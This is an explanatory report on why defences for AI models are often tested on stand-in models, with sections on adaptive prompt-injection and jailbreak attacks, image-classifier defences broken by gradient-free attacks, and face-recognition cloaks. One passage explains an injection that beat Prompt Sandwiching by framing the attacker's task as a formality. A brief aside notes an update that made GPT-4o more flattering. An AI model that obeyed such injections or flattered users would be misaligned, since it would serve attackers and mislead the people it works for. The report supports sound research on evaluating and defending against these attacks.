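# Testing AI defences on a stand-in instead of the deployed model

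## What a defence test measures and why a stand-in is used

An adversary can deliberately make a machine-learning model fail. Small changes to an image's pixels can make a classifier name the wrong object. A *jailbreak* is a carefully worded request that can get a chatbot to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker hides in a web page or an email so that an AI assistant reading it obeys the attacker instead of its user. A *defence* is any change to a model, its inputs or the system around it that is meant to make attacks like these fail. Examples include more training on known attacks and a filter that screens the model's answers.

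The *deployed system* is the system that needs defending. It consists of the model people use and its filters, instructions and other components, in the version running at a given time. Its owner can test a defence on it directly. Outside researchers often cannot, so they test on a *stand-in*, a model or system they control (papers also call it a surrogate, proxy or substitute). They publish a figure for the stand-in, and what it implies for the deployed system depends on how the two systems differ and how hard the testers tried to break the defence.

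### What the figure means

Every test of a defence assumes a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources the attacker has. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because without one the claim that the defence works is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests AI agents that browse the web, uses a typical threat model. The attacker may alter a pop-up and the look of the pages it controls, but not the user's task, the agent's instructions, the defence or the model's weights (the numbers set during training). Beating the defence by rewriting the agent's instructions would be a useful finding, but it would not refute the claim that the defence works under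 this threat model.

The *attack success rate*, or ASR, is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and *robustness* is the share that fail. If 30 of 200 injected emails get an assistant to forward a password, the ASR is 15% and the robustness is 85%. For classifiers, robustness usually means accuracy under attack. If one attack works on half of the test inputs and a different attack works on the other half, each has an ASR of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every input. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting the defence as having failed on an input if any attack in the set succeeds on it.

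A defender wants to know how well a defence works against the best attack that the threat model allows. For image classifiers, one common measure is the average, over images x with correct label y, of the maximum of L(f(x′), y), where f is the classifier, L measures how wrong its answer is, and the maximum is over every altered image x′ within a distance ε of x. A few hundred images are enough to estimate the average, but the maximum is hard to find because nobody can try every altered image. Testers can only run the attacks they have, and someone may later find a better one. Apart from sampling error, a test therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness.

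How loose that bound can be depends largely on whether the attack was static or adaptive. In a *static attack*, the tester uses a fixed set of inputs, such as a published list of jailbreak prompts, against every defence. In an *adaptive attack*, the tester designs or optimises the inputs against the particular defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran both kinds against two defences for AI agents: Spotlighting, which marks off the trusted text in a prompt with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. The static attacks from their benchmark had an ASR as low as 1%. They then had a language model repeatedly vary earlier injections, guided by how well those had worked, and the ASR rose above 95% for both defences. One injection that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a formality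 to complete before the user's own. Repeating the user's request does little against that, because the model can carry out both tasks.

How well an attacker can adapt depends on their access to the model. *White-box access* means access to a model's parameters and internal states, which anyone who downloads an open model has. *Black-box access* means sending inputs and seeing outputs, as every chatbot user does. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also recognises grey-box cases, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters. More access allows stronger attacks, so a defence that survives a proper white-box test should also survive black-box attackers, but one that survives black-box attackers may still fail a white-box test. Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, following the old principle in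 cryptography that a design should stay safe after it is published.

An attacker without white-box access to the target can still exploit *transfer*, which occurs when an attack built on one model also works on another. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute, builds a white-box attack on it, and sends the result to the target. NIST mentions researchers who got past the security company Proofpoint's email protection by training a shadow model and applying what they learned from it to the real system. Similarly, a protection that works on one model may or may not work on another.

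### Why the deployed system is out of reach

The developers of the most capable language models mostly keep the weights private. Outsiders cannot inspect the internal states of such a model or alter it, so an academic who invents a defence that requires further training cannot install it in a commercial chatbot. Nasr and colleagues tested three defences of this kind, which train the model on examples of attacks: Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign, against prompt injection. Prompt Sandwiching is easier to install because it requires control only of the input text, which a developer building an application on a commercial model has.

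The model is also only one part of the deployed system. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic added classifiers to Fable 5, which are separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or requests aimed at copying the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the answer. A researcher who sends jailbreaks to Fable 5 may therefore be measuring the classifiers or Opus 4.8's refusals, and learning little about how Fable 5's own weights respond. Users are notified of the switch, but they don't get a copy of the classifiers to experiment on. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November versions the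 same way, as one model with two sets of safeguards. OpenAI describes combining refusals trained into the model with system-level classifiers, classifiers that work on the model's internal activations, and detection of abuse after the fact.

Such layers are hard to tell apart from outside. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives an example. In 2023, researchers optimised jailbreaks on open models and found that they also worked on the largest commercial ones. Soon afterwards, some of the commercial models withstood these attacks. Outsiders could not tell whether the developers had made the models themselves more robust or added a filter for prompts of that kind, and the two explanations have very different implications for the next attack.

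The deployed system can also change while its name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that a public model name refers to a combination of weights, hidden instructions, filters, settings and hardware, any of which the provider can replace without telling anyone. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably more flattering, and the company withdrew it within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so people who had evaluated GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

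Using a dated *snapshot*, one version of a model that may share its public name with others, only partly solves this problem. Ristea and Mavroudis sent repeated, identical requests to six OpenAI model names over two months and recorded the code with which OpenAI labels the configuration behind each answer. Even the steadiest snapshot returned 37 different codes, though a new code may reflect only different hardware or serving software. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked the models' behaviour instead. Every hour for more than four months, they sent a single letter to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and recorded the probabilities of the first piece of text in the reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes across seven of ten providers and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but they had set a high threshold for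 flagging a change, and a test of this sort would probably miss a filter outside the model. Silent changes seem to occur, but unevenly across providers, and an outsider who notices one still does not learn what changed.

In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) contrast the present with a time when researchers knew a model's architecture, training data and training method. Researchers could then say precisely what a defence protected and compare it with the next one. With a closed system, they cannot confirm that a behaviour persists from one snapshot of the model to the next, and they have no fixed target on which to compare two defences. If one group breaks a chatbot in 60% of attempts and another group breaks it in 20% a year later, the two figures don't show why the rate fell.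 The developer may have found a better defence or patched the particular prompts that the first group published, or the second group may have been worse at attacking.

Rando and colleagues consider the objection that newer models are demonstrably harder to attack and that layers of undisclosed safeguards do protect users. They grant much of this, but answer that the improvement concerns the average attack, whereas security depends on the worst one, and that secrecy prevents the adaptive tests that would reveal the worst case. This seems right, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's title, because closed systems may be improving even if outsiders cannot measure it. Their argument also explains the appeal of an open model on one's own machine, which stays the same from one day to the next and which other researchers can download and attack.

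### Three substitutions

In the most visible substitution, a researcher who wants to protect a large commercial assistant trains the defence into an open model instead, often a much smaller one. The assistant could turn out to be more or less robust than the stand-in, because a more capable model might be better at noticing that an instruction comes from the wrong source, but also better at carrying out a complicated instruction that an attacker has slipped in.

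The defence itself may also be a stand-in. When its inventors have not released their code, data or trained weights, anyone who wants to test it must rebuild it from the published description, and the result is called a *re-implementation*. Carlini and colleagues report that the researchers who re-examined a batch of defences from a 2018 conference spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. The rebuilt defence may also differ from the original, because an eight-page conference paper rarely has room for every detail, and a detail the inventors left out as unimportant may be the one that made the defence work.

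The attack can also be a stand-in, if the tester builds or tunes it on something other than the defended system. One example is a static list of jailbreak prompts that worked on earlier models. Another is an attack that the tester optimises on an undefended copy in the hope that it transfers. A third is a general-purpose attack program run with its default settings, which its makers tuned on other targets. This substitution is easy to miss because the model and the defence in the test may both be genuine. Even a company with full access to its own deployed system makes it if it tests that system only with last year's prompts.

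### Splitting the error into three gaps

A single test can contain all of these substitutions, so it helps to split the resulting error by source. r(D, M) denotes the robustness of defence D on model M under the strongest attack within a fixed budget. The test is meant to measure r(D, deployed). The error in a published figure is that figure minus r(D, deployed). This error is the sum of an *attack gap*, a *defence gap* and a *model gap*. The numbers in the table are invented.

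| Part of the error | Definition | Invented example, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Attack gap | reported figure − r(rebuilt D, stand-in) | 98 − 40 = 58 |
| Defence gap | r(rebuilt D, stand-in) − r(D, stand-in) | 40 − 45 = −5 |
| Model gap | r(D, stand-in) − r(D, deployed) | 45 − 30 = 15 |
| Total error | reported figure − r(D, deployed) | 98 − 30 = 68 |

The sum is correct by arithmetic alone, because each intermediate quantity is added once and subtracted once. In the example, a paper reports that a rebuilt defence on a stand-in stops 98% of attacks. The strongest attack within the budget lowers that to 40%. The original defence would have stopped 45% on the same stand-in, so the rebuilt version was slightly worse. On the deployed system, the original stops 30%. Someone who assumed the 98% applied to the deployed system would be wrong by 68 points, only 15 of which come from the choice of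 stand-in.

The attack gap cannot be negative if the reported figure and r(rebuilt D, stand-in) use the same inputs and the same definition of success, and the budget covers the original attack. The reported figure comes from some attack on the rebuilt defence and the stand-in. An attacker with the whole budget could run that same attack, so the strongest attack does at least as well, and r(rebuilt D, stand-in) cannot exceed the reported figure. In a small sample, chance can still push the measured gap slightly below zero.

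No such argument applies to the other gaps. The defence gap is negative if the re-implementation leaves out something that mattered, and positive if it adds something helpful, such as more varied training data. The model gap is positive if the stand-in is easier to protect than the deployed system and negative if it is harder. The name "model gap" is a little too narrow, because the gap includes everything else that differs between the two systems, including filters.

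Errors can cancel because their signs can differ. Suppose the invented example stays the same except that the deployed system's extra filters let it hold at 90%. The model gap is then −45 points and the total error is only 8 points. The published 98% looks nearly right, even though the attack behind it was just as weak as before.

The split also depends on the order of the steps. The table changes the defence first and the model second. Suppose the rebuilt defence would score 20% on the deployed system. Changing the model first then gives a model gap of 40 − 20 = 20 points and a defence gap of 20 − 30 = −10 points. The total is still 10 points, but the split differs from the one in the table. The "15 points" is therefore not a fixed property of the stand-in that can be subtracted from the result for the next defence tested on it.

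An outsider can measure at least part of the attack gap, because they have both the rebuilt defence and the stand-in. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) makes a similar measurement on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Defences with a low ASR under static attacks had an ASR of up to 50% under adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so the comparison used a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, and the figure may not carry over to the full benchmark. Any such measurement is a lower bound on the attack gap, since a stronger attack may exist.

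Measuring the defence gap requires access to the original defence. If its inventors have published their code and weights, or are willing to share them, an outsider can run the original and the re-implementation side by side. If the defence belongs to a company that releases neither, only the company can make the comparison. Both measurements are upper bounds on robustness, so a tester who attacks one version harder than the other can produce a gap of either sign even when the two are equally robust.

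Measuring the model gap usually requires the owner's help. If a defence needs training and the owner has not adopted it, r(D, deployed) describes a system that does not yet exist and that only the owner can create. If the defence is the company's own, outsiders can attack the deployed system through its public interface and obtain an upper bound on r(D, deployed), but they have no copy of the defence to put on a stand-in. Outsiders can measure the gap themselves for a defence like Prompt Sandwiching, which they can add to both systems. Even then, the tester needs the same kind of access to both. If the tester uses white-box attacks on the stand-in and black-box attacks on the deployed system, the stand-in will tend to look weaker just because of the difference in access, and this will be mistaken for a model gap.

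A tester also needs to know which version of the system produced a response. Ristea and Mavroudis propose that providers run their models inside secure hardware that signs each response together with a record of the exact configuration. A later tester could then check whether the system was still the same, but here too only the provider can set this up.

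## Image classifiers tested with attacks built on an undefended copy

Around 2017, several research groups tried to protect image classifiers by cleaning up each image before the classifier saw it. They had the finished defence on their own machines and tested it with the real model, but they used a stand-in attack, which they built on the original, unprotected classifier. They then checked whether the attack still worked with the protection switched on.

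The defence applies a transformation t to an image, and the original classifier m then labels the result. The transformation might be JPEG compression or a neural network that removes noise. The defended classifier is written m∘t. In the common test, the tester takes an image x, searches for a nearby image x′ that m gets wrong, and feeds x′ to m∘t. The defence passes if m∘t labels x′ correctly.

Testers usually build the attack on the undefended copy for a technical reason. Most strong attacks follow a *gradient*, which shows how to change each pixel slightly to increase the classifier's error. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, moves every pixel a little in that direction, brings any pixel outside the permitted range back into it, and repeats. JPEG compression rounds numbers, and a tiny change to a number usually leaves its rounded value the same. There is therefore no useful gradient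 through t, but the gradient of m alone is easy to compute.

### A two-number example

Suppose an image consists of two numbers, x1 and x2. The classifier m outputs "cat" if x1 + x2 is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The transformation t reverses the sign of x2, so the defended score is x1 − x2. The input is (0.1, 0.02), which is a cat, and the attacker may change each number by up to 0.1.

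| Input | Undefended score | Defended score |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.1, 0.02) | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Attack tuned on the undefended score (0, −0.08) | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Direct attack on the defended score (0, 0.12) | 0.12 | −0.12 |

The best way to lower x1 + x2 is to lower both numbers. This flips the undefended answer to "dog" but leaves the defended score unchanged, because the two changes cancel. An attacker who targets x1 − x2 directly can easily flip the defended answer too, by lowering x1 and raising x2. The defence therefore gets a perfect score on the common test for this input, although its true robustness is zero.

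The transferred attack can fail even if the cancellation is only partial. If the defended score were x1 − x2/2, it would start at 0.09. The transferred attack would lower it to 0.04, so the image would still be classified as a cat, while the direct attack would lower it to −0.06. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers instead of two, but the effects of small changes add up in a similar way. The transferred attack lowers the defended score through the numbers where the two gradients have the same sign and raises it through those where the signs differ.

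### PixelDefend

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable an image is, and found that adversarial images tend to be improbable. Their defence, *PixelDefend*, therefore goes through an image pixel by pixel and changes each colour value to the most probable one within 16 steps of the original, on a scale from 0 to 255. An ordinary classifier then labels the altered image.

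Song and colleagues tested PixelDefend on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8, their strongest attack reduced two undefended classifiers to 0% accuracy. With PixelDefend, the same classifiers were 46% and 61% accurate, and one that had also trained on adversarial images was 70% accurate. They also tried to attack the whole pipeline, including purification, but purification involves so many successive computations that the gradient vanished on the way back. After about ten hours on 100 images, the attack had returned the originals unchanged. They took this as evidence that adversarial images that fool the whole pipeline are hard to find, but invited others to try.

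Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, attacked defended classifiers with SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a method that does not need the classifier's gradient. At each step, SPSA draws many random patterns, each with a +1 or −1 for every number in the image x. For each pattern v, it runs the defended classifier on x + δv and x − δv for a small δ, and the difference between the two scores indicates how the score changes along v. Averaging over the patterns gives an estimate of the gradient. The method uses this estimate to change the image, moves the result back into the permitted range if necessary, and repeats the process.

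In the two-number example, the patterns (1, 1) and (−1, −1) leave the defended score unchanged, so they contribute nothing. The patterns (1, −1) and (−1, 1) each contribute (2, −2). The average over all four is (1, −1), which is exactly the gradient of x1 − x2. SPSA finds this gradient without using the internals of t, but it takes a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues used batches of 8,192 patterns and up to 100 steps per image.

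They first rebuilt PixelDefend and found that it kept 75% accuracy at a perturbation of 8 against attacks built on the undefended network. Attacking the whole pipeline with SPSA cut this to about 10%. The original paper's corresponding results were all below 75%, and measured from its figure of 46%, the drop would be 36 points instead of 65. They could test only 100 images, and their version purified images by gradient steps instead of pixel by pixel, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

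A second group reached the same conclusion by another route, so it doesn't depend on those details. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, rebuilt PixelDefend with a different version of PixelCNN and reduced its accuracy to 9%. Their attack runs each image through the real purifier but computes the gradient as if the purifier did nothing. This is a fair approximation when t changes images only slightly, but it would fail in the two-number example, where t reverses a sign. Two rebuilt versions and two unrelated attacks gave almost the same result, so a mistake in one re-implementation is an unlikely explanation, and nearly all of the error was an attack gap.

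### Four other defences

Uesato and colleagues tested four more defences. Three were for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and were tested with a perturbation of only 2.

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier kind of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10, perturbation 8) | 75% | about 10% |
| JPEG compression (ImageNet, 2) | 15% | 0% |
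| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet, 2) | 36% | about 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser (ImageNet, 2) | 75% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10, 8) | 47% | no meaningful reduction |

The denoiser is the clearest example in the table. It had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks whose makers didn't know which defence they were facing. Because it is an ordinary neural network, gradients pass through it, and a tester can run PGD on the denoiser and the classifier as a single network. Uesato and colleagues did this and reduced accuracy to zero. The denoiser's inventors had described their own evaluation as white-box, but they had built the attack on the undefended classifier.

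The earlier test of random resizing and padding was less naive. The inventors had built their attack on 21 fixed padding patterns at once so that it wouldn't depend on a single one, but it still overfitted to those 21. The stronger attack drew new random patterns at every step and optimised the average result.

Adversarial training, or training the classifier on adversarial images, is a control here. It adds no transformation, and the earlier figure of 47% already came from a direct PGD attack. SPSA did slightly worse than PGD, leaving 51% accuracy, and it succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. SPSA therefore doesn't defeat every defence, and the sharp drops in accuracy in the other rows reflect those defences and how their inventors tested them.

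### Gradient masking, and why transfer tests still help

A defence causes *gradient masking* if it leaves the attacker without a useful gradient. Adversarial images still exist, but the usual search can't find them. Athalye and colleagues use the term *obfuscated gradients* for defences whose design makes this unavoidable. Some contain steps such as rounding, which have no proper gradient. Others make random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice is wrong for the next. A third group, which includes PixelDefend, uses such long computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 that supposedly withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

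Transfer attacks have an advantage when a defence masks its model's gradient, because the attacker optimises on another model whose gradient is intact. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend a transfer test as a check on the direct attack. The direct attack has white-box access, so it should succeed more often. If the transferred attack does better, the direct attack isn't working properly, probably because the gradient is masked.

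A defence called thermometer encoding shows how the check works. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-step scale becomes 1111110000. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own white-box attack. In the same paper, images built on a separate, adversarially trained model lowered accuracy to 67%. A good white-box attack should have lowered it at least that far. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The transfer test had correctly indicated that the original white-box attack was weak, but its 67% figure was still 37 points too high.

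Carlini and colleagues advise using a substitute as similar as possible to the defended model and trained on the same data. If the defence adds layers to an existing classifier, that classifier is a good first substitute. They also suggest using an adversarially trained model, and attacks that fool several substitutes at once. Images that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence are the better choice, since they are more likely to fool the defended model too.

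The first suggestion is the same test that gave misleading results for PixelDefend and the denoiser. Carlini and colleagues recommend the transfer test in addition to a direct attack, to catch mistakes, whereas the earlier papers used it as the main evidence.

### Which substitute works best

Later measurements suggest that the undefended copy, though convenient, is often a poor substitute for a defended model, and that attacks work best when the substitute and the target are either both defended or both undefended. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine transfer attacks against 66 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, which made errors on 12.28% of images without any attack. The best attack from undefended substitutes added 4.61 percentage points to that error rate, while the best attack from a defended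 substitute added 17.19 points, almost four times as much. Against undefended classifiers, undefended substitutes added 71 points on average, compared with 22 for the most effective of the three defended ones.

Fenaux and colleagues tested whether more robust substitutes produce stronger attacks. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers by accuracy under a standard white-box attack, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used those ten as substitutes against the rest. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between the substitute's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that the substitute's robustness matters little. That is a reasonable working rule, but a correlation of 0.5 isn't negligible, and with ten models it is hard to tell a moderate relationship from none.

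The paper also examines whether a company should hide that its model is defended, since an attacker benefits from knowing. When the attacker could choose the best of the nine attacks, disclosure did not hurt the defender on CIFAR-10 and left it 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet. The trade-off in the paper's title is therefore small in this setting, and much smaller than the error from testing only with undefended substitutes.

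Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, compare attacks built on an undefended copy, on a defended substitute and on the target itself. The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common type of classifier, tested on ImageNet-style photographs with a perturbation of 4. Images made by running PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the target 0.4% of the time. Running PGD on three adversarially trained classifiers of other types raised the rate to about 7%, and running it on the target itself raised it to 32.2%. Attacks built on a substitute with the same kind of defence were far more successful than those built on one with only the same architecture, but they still missed most of the failures that the direct attack found.

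Using the right substitute made a much larger difference for purifiers, the modern relatives of PixelDefend. DiffPure adds noise to an image, then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. Images built on the undefended classifier beat DiffPure 6.0% of the time. Wang and colleagues then put a different, faster diffusion purifier in front of the classifier and attacked that combination. The resulting images beat DiffPure 63.6% of the time. Across all eight purifiers they tested, the average success rate rose from about 16% to about 79%. Attacks built through a simple averaging filter, a cruder substitute, beat DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. The attacker in these experiments had exact knowledge of the classifier behind the purifier, which an outsider might not have.

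The choice of substitute can also distort comparisons between defences. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a basic attack built on four undefended classifiers at once beat the high-level guided denoiser 63.0% of the time and DiffPure 20.6% of the time. Some of DiffPure's large apparent lead may be due to the fact that none of the substitutes included a diffusion purifier.

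*The Scissors Effect* (2026) examines input diversity, a standard technique in transfer attacks. The attacker resizes the image at random during the search so that the attack doesn't depend too closely on the substitute. This strengthens the attack in some cases and weakens it in others, so a tester who always does it may make a defence look better than it is.

Studies agree less on whether robust models make better substitutes in general. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 types of classifier adversarially and compared them with ordinary versions. In their transfer test, eight adversarially trained targets averaged about 64% accuracy on clean images, 48% on attacks from ordinary models and 13% on attacks from adversarially trained ones. This fits the other results. But Awad and colleagues found attacks from adversarially trained models slightly stronger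 against ordinary targets, which kept 27% accuracy instead of 33%, whereas Fenaux and colleagues found them much weaker.

The size of the perturbation may explain much of this. Awad and colleagues allowed changes of 16, compared with 4 or 8 in the other study. Wang and colleagues warn that changes of 16 can damage an image enough to cause errors in many models, even if the models share no weakness. In their tests at 16, images made with plain PGD on one adversarially trained classifier fooled ordinary classifiers more than two thirds of the time. At 4, images made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 only 5.6% of the time. The studies also used different attacks and models, so this explanation is tentative.

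Awad and colleagues suggest that defended models share weaknesses because they respond to similar features. In a picture of an ostrich, their adversarially trained model relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied more on feather texture and background. If robust models all depend on the same visible parts of an object, a change that disrupts those parts should affect them all. Wang and colleagues found that the sensitive regions of robust classifiers overlap, while those of ordinary classifiers hardly do. Both findings are correlations, but they make it less surprising that an undefended copy is a bad guide to a defended model.

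### What a failed transfer attack shows

A successful transfer attack shows that the defence fails on the images that fooled it, however the tester found them. If the attack fails, the test shows that an attacker with the same substitute, method and budget would also have failed, which can be useful to know. Fenaux and colleagues argue that transfer is the most realistic threat to many commercial systems, because companies keep their weights secret and can limit the number of queries. Despite their criticism, Uesato and colleagues accept that the denoiser was real progress against attackers who don't know which defence they face.

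Carlini and colleagues consider resistance to such uninformed attackers a bare minimum. The DiffPure result supports them, because the stronger attack there used a copy of the classifier behind the purifier and a substitute purifier of the same general kind, without access to DiffPure itself. Even under a threat model where the attacker has no access to the defence, the tester has to choose the substitute that a well-informed attacker would choose, which is rarely the undefended copy.

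A failed transfer attack can't show that the defended model has few adversarial images. The high-level guided denoiser lost almost no accuracy to the transferred attack but all of it to a direct one. Confirming that the attack worked on its own substitute isn't enough either, since the attack in the two-number example did that too. The claim that the model has few adversarial images becomes more credible when direct attacks with and without gradients also fail, and fail on nearly the same images, as happened with adversarial training. Most of the evidence then comes from the direct attacks, which a tester can run only with access to the defended model.

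## Face-recognition cloaks tested on substitute recognisers

People who want to keep their faces out of a recognition system usually can't test a defence on that system, and may not know who runs it. Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021) are free tools that alter a person's photos before they go online. If a company uses the altered photos to learn that person's face, its recogniser should fail to identify the person in new, unaltered photos. The alteration is called a *cloak*, and whoever runs the recogniser is called the *tracker*. Both tools' developers designed the cloaks using recognisers they could download or train themselves, hoping the cloaks would also work against the tracker's recogniser.

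### How a cloak works

A face recogniser finds the face in a photo and moves it to a standard position and size. A neural network called a *feature extractor* then turns the face into a vector, or list of numbers, so that two photos of the same person get similar vectors. To identify someone in a new photo, the recogniser finds the closest vector in its gallery of named photos and returns the name attached to it. Some systems instead train a classifier on the named photos.

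In an invented example, an extractor represents each face as two numbers. Alice's ordinary photos have vectors near (0, 0) and Bob's are at (3, 0). Alice posts only cloaked photos, which the extractor places at (9, 9). A street camera then photographs her, and the extractor places that picture at (1, 0). Bob's photos are 2 away and Alice's cloaked ones are about 12 away, so the recogniser identifies her as Bob. A different extractor might place the same cloaked photos at (1, 1), only 1 away from the camera picture, and the recogniser would identify her as Alice.

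The tool in *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) picks a second person whose vectors are very unlike the user's. It then searches for an altered version x′ of the user's photo that minimises the distance between Φ(x′) and Φ(t), where Φ is the extractor and t is the second person's photo. A limit on visible change keeps x′ looking like the user.

*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) alters a photo to move its vector away from the user's own instead of towards someone else's, using four extractors at once. The method maximises the average of ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(x′))‖² and ‖f(A(x)) − f(A(G(x′)))‖² over the four, minus a penalty for visible change. Here x is the original photo, x′ is the altered photo, f is an extractor, A finds and aligns the face, and G blurs the photo. Including A makes the search allow for the tracker's cropping and rescaling. The blurred term favours smooth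 changes that survive a noise filter.

The usual measure of success is the *protection rate*, the share of new, unaltered photos of the user that the recogniser gets wrong.

### Tests on commercial services

Shan and colleagues first tested Fawkes on recognisers they had built. When the user and the tracker used the same feature extractor, the protection rate was 100%. Cloaks worked less well when the extractors differed, but building them on adversarially trained extractors raised the rate to at least 95%.

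The researchers then tested the cloaks on three commercial services, using 82 photos of one of the paper's co-authors. They uploaded 50 cloaked photos to each service and asked it to identify the person in the other 32. Cloaks built on an ordinary extractor gave 100% protection against Microsoft Azure Face, 34% against Amazon Rekognition and none against the Chinese service Face++. Cloaks built on an adversarially trained extractor gave 100% protection against all three.

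In January 2021, Cherepanova and colleagues published a much larger test of both tools. They used FaceScrub, a collection of photos of 530 celebrities, and cloaked the gallery photos of 100 of them. For Amazon they also added a million photos of other people. They ran Fawkes at its highest setting, using its makers' code. The table gives the share of new photos that each service still recognised.

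| Service and measure | Unaltered gallery photos | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among the 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Chance can't explain the difference between 100% protection and roughly 25%. Even with only 32 photos, a perfect score makes a true recognition rate above about 9% unlikely, at least for that one face. The scoring may explain some of the difference, because Amazon's service reports a match only if the similarity exceeds a threshold, whereas Cherepanova and colleagues counted the closest match. A cloak could lower the similarity below the threshold and still leave the user as the closest match.

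The services may also have changed. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the Fawkes team reported signs in early 2021 that Azure had undergone adversarial training against their cloaks. The Fawkes and LowKey teams had both tested real services, so the disagreement doesn't come from using a stand-in. A test on a deployed system can also go out of date, or depend heavily on what counts as a match.

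Stand-ins predicted the results of the larger test well. Cherepanova and colleagues had trained eight recognisers with methods designed for faces. These recognised 71% to 78% of new photos of Fawkes users and at most 0.6% of new photos of LowKey users, very close to the commercial figures. The gap between stand-ins and deployed models was therefore small for those services at that time, although four of the eight stand-ins had also been used to build the LowKey cloaks.

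LowKey worked less well on full-size photos. In a test with ten people, Amazon's 50 closest matches included the right person 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.4% in the main test. Cherepanova and colleagues attribute this to the unknown ways the services detect, align and rescale faces, which affect large images more. They also warn that specially designed recognisers might defeat LowKey.

### Changing only the recogniser

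Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues tested how well cloaks work against other recognisers in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022. They call the user the attacker, because cloaked photos corrupt the tracker's data, and the tracker the defender. This report treats the cloak as the defence, so what they call an "adaptive defence" is an adaptive attack on the cloak.

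The researchers also used FaceScrub, with 70% of each person's photos as the online collection and 30% as new photos to identify. In each experiment, one user cloaked all of their own online photos, while the other 529 people cloaked none. The recogniser gave each new photo the name of its nearest neighbour in the gallery. The researchers repeated each experiment with 20 different users and averaged the results.

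They tested LowKey and two versions of Fawkes, 0.3 from July 2020 and 1.0 from April 2021. They ordered the extractors by the date when everything needed to build each one was public. These ranged from standard face models, the oldest, to MagFace, a face model from March 2021, and CLIP, OpenAI's general image model from January 2021, which they adapted to faces.

| Cloak | Extractor | Protection rate |
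|---|---|---|
| None | WebFace | 8% |
| Each of the three | WebFace, which Fawkes 0.3 was built on | 55–77% |
| Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M, which it was built on | 100% |
| Fawkes 1.0 | MagFace | 0% (one user) |
| LowKey | MagFace | 100% (one user) |
| LowKey | Adapted CLIP | 16% |
| Half Fawkes 0.3, half Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M | 6% |
| Each of the three | WebFace, retrained on cloaked photos | no better than without a cloak |

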